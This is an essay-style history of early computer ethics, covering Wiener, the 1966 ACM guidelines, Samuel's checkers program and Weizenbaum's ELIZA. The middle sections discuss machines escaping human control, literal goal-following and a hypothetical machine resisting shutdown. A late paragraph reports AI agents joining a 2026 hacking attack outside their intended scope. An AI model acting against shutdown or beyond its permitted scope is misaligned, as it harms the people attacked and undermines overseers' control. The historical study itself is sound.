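# The Birth of Computer Ethics, 1950 to 1985

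## What moral problems did people see in the first computers?

Computer ethics is the study of moral problems that computers create or change. It is a branch of applied ethics, the part of moral philosophy that deals with practical fields such as medicine or business. Questions in applied ethics require knowledge of the field. For example, deciding whether a doctor may break a patient's confidence to protect a third person takes a fair amount of medical knowledge. The American mathematician Norbert Wiener began publishing his worries about computers in the late 1940s, and computer professionals developed a different set of concerns in the 1960s. Computer ethics got its name and its first university courses in the second half of the 1970s.

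### The machines of 1950

People who worried about the first computers worried about what large organisations would do with them. Few computers existed in 1950, and most belonged to military agencies, government laboratories and universities. Nobody could yet steal software from a neighbour or break into a stranger's files. A computer was a roomful of vacuum tubes that did arithmetic and logic at high speed, and operators fed in its instructions on punched cards, tape or magnetised wire. In a 1969 essay reprinted in *Computer Ethics* (Weckert, 2007), Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), recalled one of the first computers he had worked on. It held 800 "words" (a word being roughly one number or instruction), filled a very large room, needed its own cooling plant and cost about $750,000.

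Wiener, who taught at MIT, came to the subject through anti-aircraft guns. A shell takes time to reach an aeroplane, so the gunner has to aim at where the plane will be. Planes in the Second World War flew too fast for a person to calculate this, so a machine had to predict the meeting point and pass it to the gun. In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, Wiener (1950) explained to general readers how the gun then corrects its position. Suppose the gun is ordered to swing to 40 degrees but, stiff with cold grease, has reached only 34. A sensor measures the lag of 6 degrees and gives the gun an extra push. At 39 degrees the lag is 1 and the push is small. In the simplest version, the push equals *k*(*d* − *a*), where *d* is the ordered position, *a* is the actual position and *k* is a constant chosen by the engineer. If *k* is too large, the gun overshoots, the correction pulls it back too far,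 and the swings may widen until the gun is useless. If *k* is within the right limits, the gun performs much the same whether the grease is warm or cold.

Feedback means using information about the results of an action to correct the next one. In the 1954 edition Wiener defined it as control "on the basis of its actual performance rather than its expected performance". He saw feedback in a driver correcting a swerve and in a hand reaching for a cigar. He coined the name cybernetics, from the Greek for steersman, for the study of control and communication in animals and machines, and made it the title of a technical book in 1948.

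Joining feedback to a computer raises moral questions because the resulting machine can sense, calculate, act and correct itself without a human operator. Wiener said in *Cybernetics* that he had recognised "another social potentiality of unheard-of importance for good and for evil" well before the public knew of the atomic bomb (quoted in Bynum, *Norbert Wiener's Vision*).

Wiener had already acted on this worry. In January 1947 the *Atlantic Monthly* published his letter refusing a request from a researcher at an aircraft company, who wanted one of his wartime papers for use on guided missiles. After Hiroshima and Nagasaki, Wiener wrote, "to provide scientific information is not a necessarily innocent act". He argued that such missiles could serve only to kill foreign civilians indiscriminately. He admitted that the researcher could get the paper from the government anyway, but he refused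 in protest and hoped other scientists would hear of it and make up their own minds.

### Wiener's warning about work and power

The 1950 edition of Wiener's *The Human Use of Human Beings* was openly political. Steve Heims, a historian who introduced a 1989 reprint, quotes its stated purpose, which was to explain what machines could do in work once thought to need a person, and to alert readers to the harm that "a purely selfish exploitation" of such machines could do. Wiener called that edition "a protest against this inhuman use of human beings". By inhuman use he meant organisations in which every order comes from above and nothing is passed back up, an ideal he attributed to fascists and to strong men in business and government. The 1954 edition opens instead with the physics of probability and disorder. Heims found it tidier but missed the bluntness, some of which remains in the chapter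 on automatic factories.

In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, Wiener argued that a second industrial revolution had begun. In the first, machines replaced people and animals as a source of power. In the second, they would replace at least low-level human judgement. The 1954 edition describes such a factory in some detail. Photoelectric cells, thermometers and thickness gauges serve as sense organs. A central computer compares their readings with its taped instructions, and motors, clutches and tools carry out the result. The sensors then report on the finished work, so the whole plant runs on feedback. The same computer can check quality by sampling and keep the cost accounts, which is why Wiener wrote in 1954 that "the machine plays no favorites between manual labor and white-collar labor". He expected corner groceries and garages to escape automation, and farm labourers to escape it partly,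 because their work was too small in scale or too varied.

The obvious objection to automatic factories was the price of computers, but Wiener expected it to fall. He argued that a large computer cost hundreds of thousands of dollars because nearly every one was a new model. If computers were built in tens or twenties to a fixed design, a large one might cost tens of thousands, and a smaller one that could run a factory might cost a few thousand. He expected the new tools to take ten to twenty years "to come into their own", or less than five if a major war made labour scarce.

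Wiener wrote in 1954 that the automatic machine is "the precise economic equivalent of slave labor", whether or not it has feelings. An owner pays only for the upkeep of a slave or a machine. A free worker who competes with either can't charge much more than that upkeep, and so has to accept the economic terms of slave labour. Wiener concluded that the coming unemployment would be so bad that "even the depression of the thirties will seem a pleasant joke". He did not trust industry to prevent it. Lumber and mining companies had taken their profit and left the public with the damage, and he saw nothing in business tradition to stop a factory owner from doing the same.

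Wiener's forecast of mass unemployment did not come true in the period he gave. About a quarter of American workers had been unemployed in 1933, but between 1950 and 1974 the annual rate never reached 7 per cent, although automatic control did spread through industry. The weak step in his argument was the assumption that workers who lost a task to a machine would also lose their livelihood. His argument about wages holds for workers who can sell only the labour that a machine also supplies, but most displaced workers could move to other work, and Wiener himself had listed trades that the machines would not reach. He also complained that owners would take the gains while workers and the public bore the losses. That complaint doesn't depend on the total number of jobs, so the unemployment figures don't refute it.

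He was also less gloomy than the quotations suggest. He thought the end of repetitive factory work might be good in the long run if people used the leisure well. Between the two editions he took part in two large meetings with business managers, and in 1954 he wrote that he no longer felt "as thoroughly pessimistic" as before. According to Bynum, he also met union leaders and public officials to discuss rules that might limit the harm.

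Wiener also feared the use of computers to govern people. Dominique Dubarle, a Dominican friar who reviewed *Cybernetics* in *Le Monde* in December 1948, had imagined a *machine à gouverner*, a computer that would let a state manage populations by predicting their behaviour. Wiener thought that such a machine would have no power of its own. The danger, he wrote in the 1954 text, was "not from the machine itself but from what man makes of it". A few people might use it to control everyone else, or rulers might come to treat their subjects as mechanically as a machine would. He applied the same reasoning to organisations without computers. A bureau, an army or a corporation that uses its members "as cogs and levers and rods" is morally equivalent to a machine, and whoever hands it a decision remains responsible for the result. He also worried that some machines would follow their orders too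 literally, a concern he returned to in a 1960 article.

Wiener gave his standard for judging right and wrong in the 1954 chapter on law, where he defined each word of the French Revolution's motto. Liberty means that each person can develop "the full measure of the human possibilities embodied in him". Equality means that what is just between A and B "remains just when the positions of A and B are interchanged". Fraternity, which Bynum renames benevolence, is a good will between people "that knows no limits short of those of humanity itself". From these he concluded that nobody may use a strong position to force a hard bargain on someone else, and that whatever compulsion a state needs must involve "no unnecessary infringement of freedom".

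His examples in that chapter are legal: imprisonment for debt, forced labour to pay off debts, and treaties in which American settlers believed they were buying land while the Indians believed they were granting hunting rights. But the principles also apply reasonably well to the factory and the governing machine. A worker who must match a machine's price or go hungry bargains under duress, and an employer who imagined changing places with that worker would probably not call the terms fair. Someone who only passes orders down a line has little chance to develop their abilities.

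The basis for the principles is less clear. Bynum derives them from Wiener's view of human nature. An ant's rigid body limits what it can learn, whereas a human can spend almost half a lifetime learning, so a good life consists in using that capacity and a just society leaves room for it. Wiener does make the comparison with the ant, but the tighter derivation seems to be more Bynum's work than his. When Wiener discusses justice, he says that ideas of it have varied as widely as the world's religions, and he doubts that anyone can justify them by "any higher sanction than our moral code". He offers the three principles as what he and those around him, heirs to a liberal and mainly Western tradition, consider necessary.

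### Rules for the people who ran the computers

By the mid-1960s computers kept bank accounts, which gave programmers opportunities for fraud that bank clerks had never had. One 23-year-old programmer worked for a firm that processed cheque accounts for the National City Bank of Minneapolis, where he had an account himself. In June 1966 he expected to be overdrawn by $334 for a few days, so he altered the program to skip his account when it listed overdrafts. The daily postings still showed the debt, but the bank's staff relied on the list. By September he owed $1,357. The staff caught him when the computer broke down and they had to do a day's work by hand. He repaid the money, and in January 1967 a court gave him a suspended sentence and two years' probation.

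Donn Parker told this story in *Communications of the ACM* in March 1968 and called the case the first federal prosecution for criminal use of a computer. Parker worked for the Control Data Corporation and chaired the professional standards committee of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main American society for people in computing. He had been collecting such cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Ethics* quotes his remark that it seemed people who entered the computer centre "left their ethics at the door".

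The larger public dispute was over privacy. Officials in Washington had proposed a national data bank that would pool records from separate federal agencies, and critics feared it would create a file on every citizen. ACM's Washington chapter passed a resolution warning that public and private data banks could deprive people of their privacy, and urging designers to build in technical safeguards. Senator Sam Ervin, who chaired the Senate's subcommittee on constitutional rights, said in March 1967 that the computer industry should consider a code of ethics. He warned that without self-restraint, the industry would face strict laws and lose government research money.

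On 11 November 1966, ACM's council adopted a set of *Guidelines for Professional Conduct in Information Processing*, adapted from an engineering code. Some histories conflate these guidelines with ACM's first code. ACM's archive lists the guidelines in 1966 and a Code of Professional Conduct in 1972, while *A Very Short History of Computer Ethics* (Bynum, 2000) dates the code to 1973.

The guidelines have a preamble about honesty, loyalty and human welfare, followed by twelve clauses in three groups. Towards the public, a member should have proper regard for health, privacy, safety and general welfare, oppose false or exaggerated claims about computers, offer opinions only when he (the text assumes a man) has adequate knowledge, and say whom he represents when he makes a partisan statement. Towards employers and clients, he should act as a faithful agent, protect their private information,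 tell them what to expect if they overrule his judgement, take only work he is qualified for, and deliver systems that meet their specifications. Towards colleagues, he should give due credit, help others to advance, share information, and not maliciously damage reputations. If he has proof of another person's misconduct, he should report it to "the proper authority", which could mean the police, a regulator or a professional society.

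In an article that Weckert also reprints, Parker argues for the guidelines and admits their faults. Society trusts the members of a profession, he says, and the ordinary commercial rule of "let the buyer beware" can't govern dealings with them, so the public needs a written code to know what to expect and members need one to know what they owe. Much of the rest of his case is about protecting the profession itself. The press was already running headlines about monsters that check your taxes, and Parker thought his colleagues were sitting on "the proverbial powder keg", because one scandal could bring disgrace and hasty legislation. When Ervin learned of the guidelines, he replied that he found them heartening. Parker added that older professional societies had made such rules work. The American Society of Civil Engineers considered 78 formal cases between 1951 and 1964. It dismissed 48, and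 in the other 30 it admonished 16 members, suspended 18 and expelled 8.

Parker also described several difficulties. Loyalty to an employer and loyalty to the public can conflict, and the guidelines do not rank them. Parker could say only that being aware of the conflict and making an honest effort had some value. Appealing to "human welfare" does not always settle a dispute, since a programmer who builds weapons systems and one who refuses can both do so. ACM had no means to investigate complaints or to protect a member who lost a job for making one, so its council chose guidelines over an enforceable code. Louis Fein, who had helped Parker with the drafting, thought a single set of rules for the whole field was ludicrous, because a scientist answers to truth, an industrialist to fair profit, a consultant to clients and a teacher to students. Anthony Oettinger, ACM's president, replied that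 some acts are wrong under any reasonable code and that the society could start with those.

Oettinger's reply seems right for cases like the Minneapolis programmer's, but that programmer belonged to no professional society, so ACM could not have disciplined him even with a code in force. The guidelines also require a member to warn an employer who overrules him, but they don't say when he should refuse the work, which was the question Wiener had faced in 1947. Parker wanted it that way. He held that ACM should inform the government and the military of what computers can and cannot do, and "no more", leaving members to act on public policy as individual citizens. He even thought the Washington chapter had gone too far when it called for privacy laws.

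### Was Wiener the founder?

Parker's article lists fourteen references, none of them to Wiener. This fits poorly with the claim that Wiener founded computer ethics, which Terrell Bynum, a philosopher at Southern Connecticut State University, made decades later and many histories repeat. Bynum's history of 2000 dates the founding to the Second World War and credits Wiener's 1950 book with an account of the purpose of life, four principles of justice, a method of applied ethics and a list of the field's main topics. He recommends the 1954 edition over the original.

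Wiener's work certainly covers topics of later computer ethics, but its method is harder to find. Bynum grants that Wiener's discussions are often "casual and incomplete", and he reconstructs the method from what Wiener does, using vocabulary borrowed from Walter Maner and James Moor, who wrote decades later. Some of the resemblance between Wiener and the later field therefore comes from Bynum's description.

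Bynum writes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer and Information Ethics* that Wiener apparently did not see himself as creating a new branch of ethics, and so did not name it. Maner, who named the field in the 1970s, did not know of Wiener's work on the subject.

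## Can a machine escape the control of the people who built it?

Norbert Wiener returned to the problem of over-literal machines in a lecture to the American Association for the Advancement of Science in December 1959, and *Science* published a version of it on 6 May 1960. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) argued against the common opinion that nothing can come out of machines except what people have put in, and that people can therefore always step in and change what machines do. He wrote that this opinion had led many people to dismiss the Victorian novelist Samuel Butler, who predicted that machines might take control of mankind. Wiener thought Butler's prediction should be reconsidered because the machines of Butler's day supplied only power, whereas those of 1960 also did some thinking and communicating, and a few learned.

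### A program that beat its author

Wiener's main example was an IBM program that played checkers (draughts). He did not name its author in 1960, but he credited Arthur Samuel, an IBM researcher, in *God and Golem, Inc.*, a short book he finished in 1963. Samuel had described the program in July 1959 in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*.

No computer of the time could play checkers by working out every possibility. Samuel estimated that there were about 10⁴⁰ choices, and calculated that a machine examining three every billionth of a second would need 10²¹ centuries. Programs therefore had to judge positions by rough signs of who was ahead, as human players do. Wiener thought that war and business competition were like checkers in this respect, which is partly why a board game interested him.

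The simplest kind of program gives each sign a fixed weight, adds up the results for every legal move and plays the move with the highest total. In an invented example, the two signs are pieces and mobility (freedom to move), weighted 6 and 1. Move A gains one piece and loses two points of mobility, so it scores 6 − 2 = 4. Move B gains three points of mobility and no piece, so it scores 3. The program picks A. It will make the same kind of choice in every game, so an opponent who notices can use a piece as bait.

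A learning machine, in Wiener's sense, uses its past results to change how it chooses. In his account, the checkers program periodically stops playing and reviews its earlier games to find the weights that best fit the ones it won. Suppose this changes the weights to 4 and 1. Move A now scores 4 − 2 = 2, move B still scores 3, and the program picks B. The old bait may no longer work, even though nobody has programmed it to ignore the bait.

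Samuel's program looked several moves ahead, assuming that the opponent would always make the most damaging reply, and worked back to a score for the present position. Each score combined 16 weighted terms from a list of 38 that Samuel supplied, and the program replaced terms that seemed unimportant. It then compared the score with the one it had calculated a move earlier. If the new score was higher, the terms that had counted in the program's favour tended to gain weight, and those that had counted against it tended to lose weight. For practice, the program played against a second version of itself that kept the same weights throughout a game. Whenever the learning version won, the other version copied its weights.

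The program could not change the term for pieces, because Samuel used that term to define its task. In the invented example, it would have had to raise the weight on mobility instead. Doubling that weight to 2 also makes it pick B, by 6 to 2.

Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of play and training, a checkers program like Arthur Samuel's was markedly better than the person who had written it. Samuel's own figure was 8 or 10 hours of machine time. Beating Samuel was a modest standard, since he was not a checkers master. He rated another version of the program, which memorised positions instead of adjusting weights, as a better-than-average novice. *Arthur Samuel's Legacy*, from the University of Alberta, calls his work a milestone but adds that the program "never lived up to the billing". Wiener's argument required only that the program's author could not foresee its play, not that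 it play like a master. He concluded that such machines escape from their makers' "completely effective control".

### Criticism that comes too late

Wiener granted that people can probably understand any machine they build eventually, but he worried that they would understand it too late. A fast machine may finish its task before anyone understands its method, so that human criticism "may be ineffective until long after it is relevant". He compared this to a driver who sees a wall too late to stop. He argued that people's understanding of their machines has to keep pace with the machines' performance to prevent disasters.

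Learning makes that harder, because the designer no longer knows which considerations carry the most weight. In one series of 28 games played by Samuel's program, at least 20 different terms had the top weight at some point, and some of them later came back with their signs reversed.

Wiener pointed out that correcting a machine is a case of feedback, so the operator needs information about what the machine is doing as well as an off switch. He compared an operator without that information to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles and motor nerves may be sound but who can't stand up because the brain gets no signals about the body's position. An anti-aircraft gun with a strong motor and a broken position sensor would have much the same problem. Wiener also recalled the sorcerer's apprentice, who enchants a broom to carry water, can't make it stop, and might drown if he had to search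 his master's library for the right spell.

Samuel's program is a poor example of this danger. It usually took about 30 seconds per move, it regularly listed its leading terms and their weights, and Samuel could restore an earlier state by hand if the learning went wrong. He could control the program even though he couldn't predict its play, and a lost game of checkers did no harm. The argument about speed applies only to machines that act faster than their operators can follow and whose actions are hard to undo. Wiener had such a machine in mind. He thought it quite likely that learning machines would one day decide when to press the button in a nuclear war.

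### Literal-minded machines

Wiener argued that a machine for nuclear war could not learn from real wars, because enough of them to train it would probably wipe out humanity first. Its designers would have to train it on war games, as armies already trained their officers, and someone would have to write the rules for winning. If those rules left out something the country cared about, the machine might find a policy that won "a nominal victory on points" but sacrificed everything else, including national survival.

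Wiener's industrial example was a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. It might bankrupt its owner by filling the warehouse with bottles that nobody wants before the owner learns that production should have stopped six months earlier. The example illustrates an incomplete goal, but it has little to do with electronic speed, because the owner would have had six months to inspect the warehouse and notice the surplus.

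He found the same pattern in old stories about magic. In "The Monkey's Paw", by W. W. Jacobs, a man with a magic talisman wishes for £200. Soon afterwards an official from the factory where his son works tells him that the machinery has killed his son and that the company is sending £200 as consolation. The man gets exactly what he asked for, but he had not thought to add that his son should stay alive, because any human helper would have taken that for granted.

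Wiener argued that when any two agencies foreign to each other work towards a common purpose, the results will be unsatisfactory if they communicate that purpose incompletely. So people who use a machine they can't efficiently interfere with once it has started had better check that "the purpose put into the machine" is what they actually want, rather than "a colorful imitation of it".

Wiener had been telling such stories for over a decade. In 1949 the *New York Times* asked him for an essay on the coming machine age. According to Pessimists Archive's *The Original AI Doomer*, an editor turned down his first draft, then asked to combine it with the second, and Wiener declined to go on. The essay stayed unpublished until the reporter John Markoff (2013) publicized it in the same newspaper more than sixty years later. In it, Wiener warned that machines "will do what we ask them to do", which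 may differ from what we ought to ask. In an extract that Vice reprinted, he also wrote that every degree of independence given to a learning machine is "a degree of possible defiance of our wishes", and that nobody had reason to expect the genie to be well disposed towards us. His 1960 article returns to both dangers, the machine that does exactly what it is asked and the machine that defies its owner.

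Wiener called the problems of fast machines only "quasi-moral". He thought scientists faced a more directly moral problem, because science moves too slowly for any one of them to follow. Fifty years of scientific development, he wrote, are like a day in a person's life. A scientist may believe the work serves good ends but sees only a small part of the process, and so has to use some imagination to keep reconsidering that belief. Wiener rejected the assumption that using new powers faster is always better. He had acted on much the same view in 1947, when he refused to supply his paper for work on guided missiles.

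### Samuel's refutation

Samuel answered in *Science* on 16 September 1960. "A machine is not a genie," he wrote, in a passage that Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reproduces. He argued that a machine does not work by magic, has no will, and, apart from the occasional malfunction, puts out only what has been put in. Any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or subsidiary ones derived from them by the programmer's rules. He argued that anyone who thinks otherwise must either believe in magic or believe that the human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines.

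Samuel was surely right that his program had no will, but most of Wiener's argument doesn't depend on a machine having one. The war machine does what its designers told it to, and it causes harm because they left something out of the instructions and didn't notice in time. Wiener even described the purpose as something people put into the machine, which is close to Samuel's own account.

A program can follow only the rules it was given and still produce results its programmer didn't know in advance, so it is misleading to claim that nothing comes out except what has been put in. Samuel wrote in his own paper that he gave the program a list of terms whose correct signs and weights were "unknown and unspecified", and the program worked out values for them. He could reply that these values were subsidiary intentions, since they followed from his rules. But that would mean a programmer can have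 "intentions" without knowing what they are, which is more or less what worried Wiener.

Another detail in the 1959 paper helps to settle how far the two men disagreed. Samuel noted that if he reversed the sign of the term for pieces, the program would play "give-away" checkers, in which a player tries to lose pieces. Learning would then only make it better at losing them. If a programmer reversed the sign by mistake, Samuel could rightly say that the goal had come from a human being and that the machine had not rebelled. But Wiener could rightly say that the program would get steadily better at the wrong game and could never correct the error, because it could not change that term. Samuel's reply establishes who is responsible for the goal, but not that this person will find the mistake before it does damage.

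A stronger reply to Wiener would have been that designers can slow a machine down, make it report what it is doing, or require a person to approve any step that can't be undone. Wiener's warning allows for these safeguards, because it applies only to machines that people cannot efficiently interfere with. But he gave little guidance on how to build machines that people can interfere with, or on when to refuse to build a machine at all.

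Samuel didn't change his mind. In the abstract of *Artificial Intelligence* (1962), he wrote that the field was "neither a myth nor a threat to man". In *The Future of Automatic Machinery* (1981), he praised a 1952 paper by Wiener as level-headed and contrasted it with Wiener's 1960 article. In 1952 Wiener had seen no great harm in computers, provided that people kept their primacy over their means of production. Samuel thought that Wiener later developed an "almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation and died too soon to see that his fears were largely unjustified.

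The contrast is real, but smaller than Samuel made it out to be. Even in the calm paper, Wiener had written that the danger of machines lay in their being "a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings", and had denied that they had an independent will. The bottle factory and the war game fit that description exactly. Samuel's explanation of Wiener's calm also weakens his criticism. He said that Wiener had been complacent in 1952 partly because he believed that computers would always be severely limited, and that the growth in their speed and complexity had since proved him wrong. If so, Wiener had a good reason to become less calm, since by 1960 he knew of a program that could beat its author.

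### Does an intelligent machine become a master?

Samuel's objection has more force against Wiener's comparison with slavery. Wiener had compared machines to slaves in 1954 to make a point about wages, and he now used the comparison to make a point about control. Slavery is cruel, he wrote, but also self-contradictory. An owner wants a slave who is intelligent enough to help and who also obeys completely, and "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together". He imagined a Greek philosopher who belonged to a less intelligent Roman and ended up directing his master's actions. As machines became more capable, he thought, the catastrophe Butler had foreseen would come "nearer and nearer".

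The Greek philosopher had wishes of his own that his master's orders interfered with, but the checkers program has nothing like those wishes. The comparison is also hard to reconcile with the example of the bottle factory, which ruins its owner by obeying too exactly. The two ideas may be compatible, because a machine must interpret its orders to avoid following them with disastrous literalness, and that freedom to interpret also allows it to depart from them. Wiener came close to this thought in the 1949 essay, but he didn't work it out in 1960.

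How much more the argument needs depends on what "dominance" means. It might mean only that people come to rely on advice they can't check, as the Roman relied on his slave. That doesn't require the machine to have a will, and Wiener seems to have had something like it in mind when he told U.S. News & World Report, in *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, that the danger of computers getting the upper hand was "essentially intellectual laziness". Butler's prediction that machines would take control of mankind requires more, because a machine would have to keep going while people tried to stop it. It might do so without feelings if it could work out that being switched off would keep it from its goal, but Wiener didn't make that argument, and Samuel's program looked ahead only at moves on the board. Wiener thought that the brain would stay ahead of machines at some level of reasoning for a long time.

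Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems act according to human intentions or values, now cite Wiener's sentence about the purpose put into the machine as an early statement of their problem. In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) traces the concern back at least to Wiener, though he quotes the sentence without Wiener's condition that people can't interfere in time. He also doubts that there is a single, stable purpose to put in, because people disagree about what they want and AI systems may change what people want. His opening example of misalignment is a 2026 hacking attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. AI agents from OpenAI took part in the attack even though one had written that it was outside the intended scope.

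## What did Joseph Weizenbaum think computers should never be asked to do?

Joseph Weizenbaum became known for ELIZA, a fairly easy program to understand, which held typed conversations in English with people at MIT's computer terminals. When he published a description of it in January 1966, he wanted readers to think less of the program once they knew how it worked (Weizenbaum, 1966, *ELIZA*). When somebody explains such a program in plain language, he wrote, "its magic crumbles away" and the observer thinks "I could have written that".

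### How ELIZA worked

ELIZA took its keywords and replies from a separate file called a script. The best-known script, DOCTOR, imitated a psychotherapist in the tradition of Carl Rogers, who let patients do most of the talking and often turned their own statements back to them.

ELIZA scanned each sentence from left to right for keywords, giving priority to those that the script ranked higher. Each keyword came with decomposition rules, which are patterns for cutting a sentence into parts. Each pattern came with reassembly rules, which are templates for building a reply from the parts. In one of Weizenbaum's examples, "It seems that you hate me", the keyword is "you", and one of its decomposition rules is (0 YOU 0 ME), in which 0 stands for any number of words. The rule cuts the sentence into "it seems that", "you", "hate" and "me". The reassembly rule is (WHAT MAKES YOU THINK I 3 YOU). ELIZA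 replaces the 3 with the third part, "hate", and types "What makes you think I hate you". The same rules would turn "It seems that you polish me" into "What makes you think I polish you".

If the sentence has no "me" in it, the pattern fails and ELIZA tries others, the last of which fits any sentence containing "you". If it finds no keyword, it types a stock remark or goes back to something the user said earlier. In Weizenbaum's sample conversation, the user mentions near the start that a boyfriend insisted on the visit, and much later types only "Bullies". ELIZA responds with a question about whether that has anything to do with the boyfriend, which looks perceptive but was produced by reusing the earlier phrase when the program found no keyword.

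Weizenbaum had ELIZA imitate a therapist because a therapist can pretend to know almost nothing about the world. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the therapist has a reason for asking. The person typing to ELIZA makes the same assumption, and so supplies the understanding the program lacks.

### Three reactions

Explaining the program did not have the effect Weizenbaum wanted. In the introduction to *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he described three reactions that shocked him. The programmer Avdi Grimm (2023) reads the introduction aloud in *012 Computer Power and Human Reason*.

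Some psychiatrists thought that DOCTOR could develop into an almost fully automatic treatment. Kenneth Colby, a psychiatrist at Stanford, and his colleagues wrote that one computer system could handle several hundred patients an hour in hospitals that were short of therapists. They would keep the human therapist to help design and run the system, but they described that therapist as "an information processor and decision maker" following rules. Weizenbaum had assumed that helping someone with emotional troubles required sharing imaginatively in that person's experience of them.

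People who used the program also confided in it. Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him work on it for months, yet after a few exchanges she asked him to leave the room. When he suggested a way to examine everyone's conversations, people accused him of spying on their intimate thoughts. He concluded that a short exposure to a simple program "could induce powerful, delusional thinking in quite normal people".

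That conclusion goes beyond Weizenbaum's anecdotes. People also want privacy when they write in a diary, and they don't believe that the diary understands them. In *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, the geneticist Joshua Lederberg asked whether users were really confused, or whether many of them found the exercise useful while knowing that they were "at best talking to themselves".

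The third reaction came from readers who believed ELIZA had solved the general problem of getting computers to understand language. Weizenbaum had tried to tell them that no general solution was possible. He argued that people understand language only within a context, which they only partly share with one another. ELIZA avoided the problem by relying on the user to supply the context. He thought that if educated people could misjudge a small program so badly, public decisions about computers were likely to be misguided too.

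### Programs that nobody can change

By the early 1970s Weizenbaum was also worried about programs that really were hard to understand. In *On the Impact of the Computer on Society*, an article in *Science*, Weizenbaum (1972) contrasted them with the chemistry program Dendral and the mathematics program Mathlab, which rested on explicit theories. A user who thought Mathlab had given a wrong answer had to find a programming error or dispute the mathematics. Many programs used by governments and armies rested on no such theory. Weizenbaum called them "enormous patchworks of programming techniques", referring to the systems that selected targets in Vietnam and the war games in the Pentagon. Teams built these programs over many years, and most of the original programmers had left by the time anybody used them.

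At this point Weizenbaum quoted two passages from Norbert Wiener's 1960 article, on the danger that human criticism of a machine will come too late, and called the article "remarkably prescient". So Wiener directly influenced at least one of the later critics. Wiener, though, was worried about machines that were too fast for people to follow and that altered themselves by learning. Weizenbaum changed the argument to focus on patchwork programs, which were obscure because too many people had worked on them, as can happen even with a slow program that never learns.

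Weizenbaum concluded that organisations were making decisions by rules that nobody knew explicitly, and that those rules had become "immune to change", because anyone who altered a program without understanding it would probably break it. He gave the example of the operating systems of certain large computers, which nobody liked but nobody could replace because too many people depended on them. In the 1976 book he extended the point to whole institutions. In a passage quoted in Rough Type's *Eliza's world*, he warned that bringing computers into a complex human activity may be "an irreversible commitment", even if people could have managed without them at the start. "Immune" is too strong, since programmers do replace large systems, but doing so is often slow and expensive, and the cost alone may keep a bad rule in force for years.

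Weizenbaum also charged that responsibility for the decisions had "altogether evaporated". His father used to settle arguments by saying "it is written", but Weizenbaum could at least read what was written, imagine its author, and disagree. The Pentagon's systems had no authors in that sense, so nobody could argue with them. Taken literally, the charge conflicts with Wiener's view that whoever hands a decision to a machine remains responsible for the result, and with Weizenbaum's own article, in which he holds computer scientists responsible for what they do. He seems to have meant that officials stop treating the decisions as theirs, and that people who suffer from those decisions can't find anyone who will answer for them. In 1985, the philosopher James Moor returned to calculations too large for people to inspect.

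Two reviewers of the 1976 book suggested ways of living with such programs. Buchanan (1976), a Stanford computer scientist who had helped to create Dendral, wrote in *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason* that a program becomes less dangerous if it can show its line of reasoning and answer questions about its assumptions, and that a competent manager will understand its basis and be willing to override it. The other, Lederberg, thought that some problems were too complex for programs that people write out in full detail. He would treat a complex program as an experiment, "to be validated only by experience". Buchanan's proposal suits a program like Dendral better than a patchwork program whose reasoning nobody can reconstruct. Lederberg's works where mistakes are frequent enough to learn from and do little harm, which was not true of the systems that worried Wiener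 and Weizenbaum most.

ACM's Washington chapter had asked designers to build technical protections into data banks, but Weizenbaum did not want to start with safeguards. He complained that technologists ask what "electronic wizardry" will make such things safe, when a simple man might ask, "Do we need these things?" He also called it thoroughly immoral to argue that someone else will do the work anyway. Wiener had rejected that excuse when he withheld his missile paper in 1947.

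### What computers ought not to do

In *Computer Power and Human Reason*, Weizenbaum set no upper limit on how intelligent a computer might become. According to Front Porch Republic's *When Humans Prefer a Machine* (2025), he was willing to consider a future computer or robot "a kind of animal". But he thought its intelligence would be foreign to ours. A human being learns what matters by growing up among other people, with a human body. A computer's experience of the world, which he called its socialisation, has to be different, so there will always be some human concerns it does not share.

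Weizenbaum concluded that people could not decide where computers belong by asking what they can do. Angus (1979), in *Wisdom and Machines*, quotes his central claim that, because nobody yet knows how to make computers wise, "we ought not now to give computers tasks that demand wisdom". The word "now" makes this claim fairly modest, since the prohibition would end if somebody built a wise computer.

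In a passage that *The Limits of Computation* reproduces, Weizenbaum granted that computers can make judicial and psychiatric decisions and may sometimes get them right. He objected that they would do so "always and necessarily on bases no human being should be willing to accept". He therefore thought computers should never be given these decisions, however good they became. John McCarthy, who ran Stanford's artificial intelligence laboratory, had asked what a judge knows that nobody could tell a computer. The Attic's *Joe and ELIZA* quotes Weizenbaum calling this way of thinking "a monstrous obscenity".

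Suppose a computer and a good judge would both send a certain thief to prison for six months. In Weizenbaum's view, the two sentences would still differ, because the judge has some idea of what it is like to be ashamed, poor or locked up, and the computer reached the same number in another way. But people accept many conclusions from instruments that have no human experience, such as blood tests, so Weizenbaum has to explain why a prison sentence is different. His best answer is that a judge owes the defendant a kind of respect that a machine can't give.

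In the last chapter of the book, Weizenbaum applied this idea to research. He called some projects simply obscene, such as a proposal to connect an animal's visual system and brain to a computer, which he saw as an attack on life itself. He also counted as obscene any plan to replace a human function that involves "interpersonal respect, understanding, and love". That ruled out Colby's automatic therapist, even if it worked. He was slightly more lenient about projects with "irreversible and not entirely foreseeable side effects". He thought researchers should avoid these, or at least think very carefully first, and should drop them unless they met a pressing need that people could not easily meet in another way. His main example was speech recognition.

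Buchanan summarized the book's argument in three steps: it is wrong to cause people to be treated as less than whole persons; computers can never fully understand human problems; so it is wrong to give computers tasks that require understanding and empathy. He doubted that the first premise was easy to apply, because people sometimes want to be anonymous, as when they vote. He also objected that almost any interesting research on energy, communication or transport has side effects that nobody can foresee. This objection is weaker than it looks, because Buchanan ignored the exception Weizenbaum made for pressing needs.

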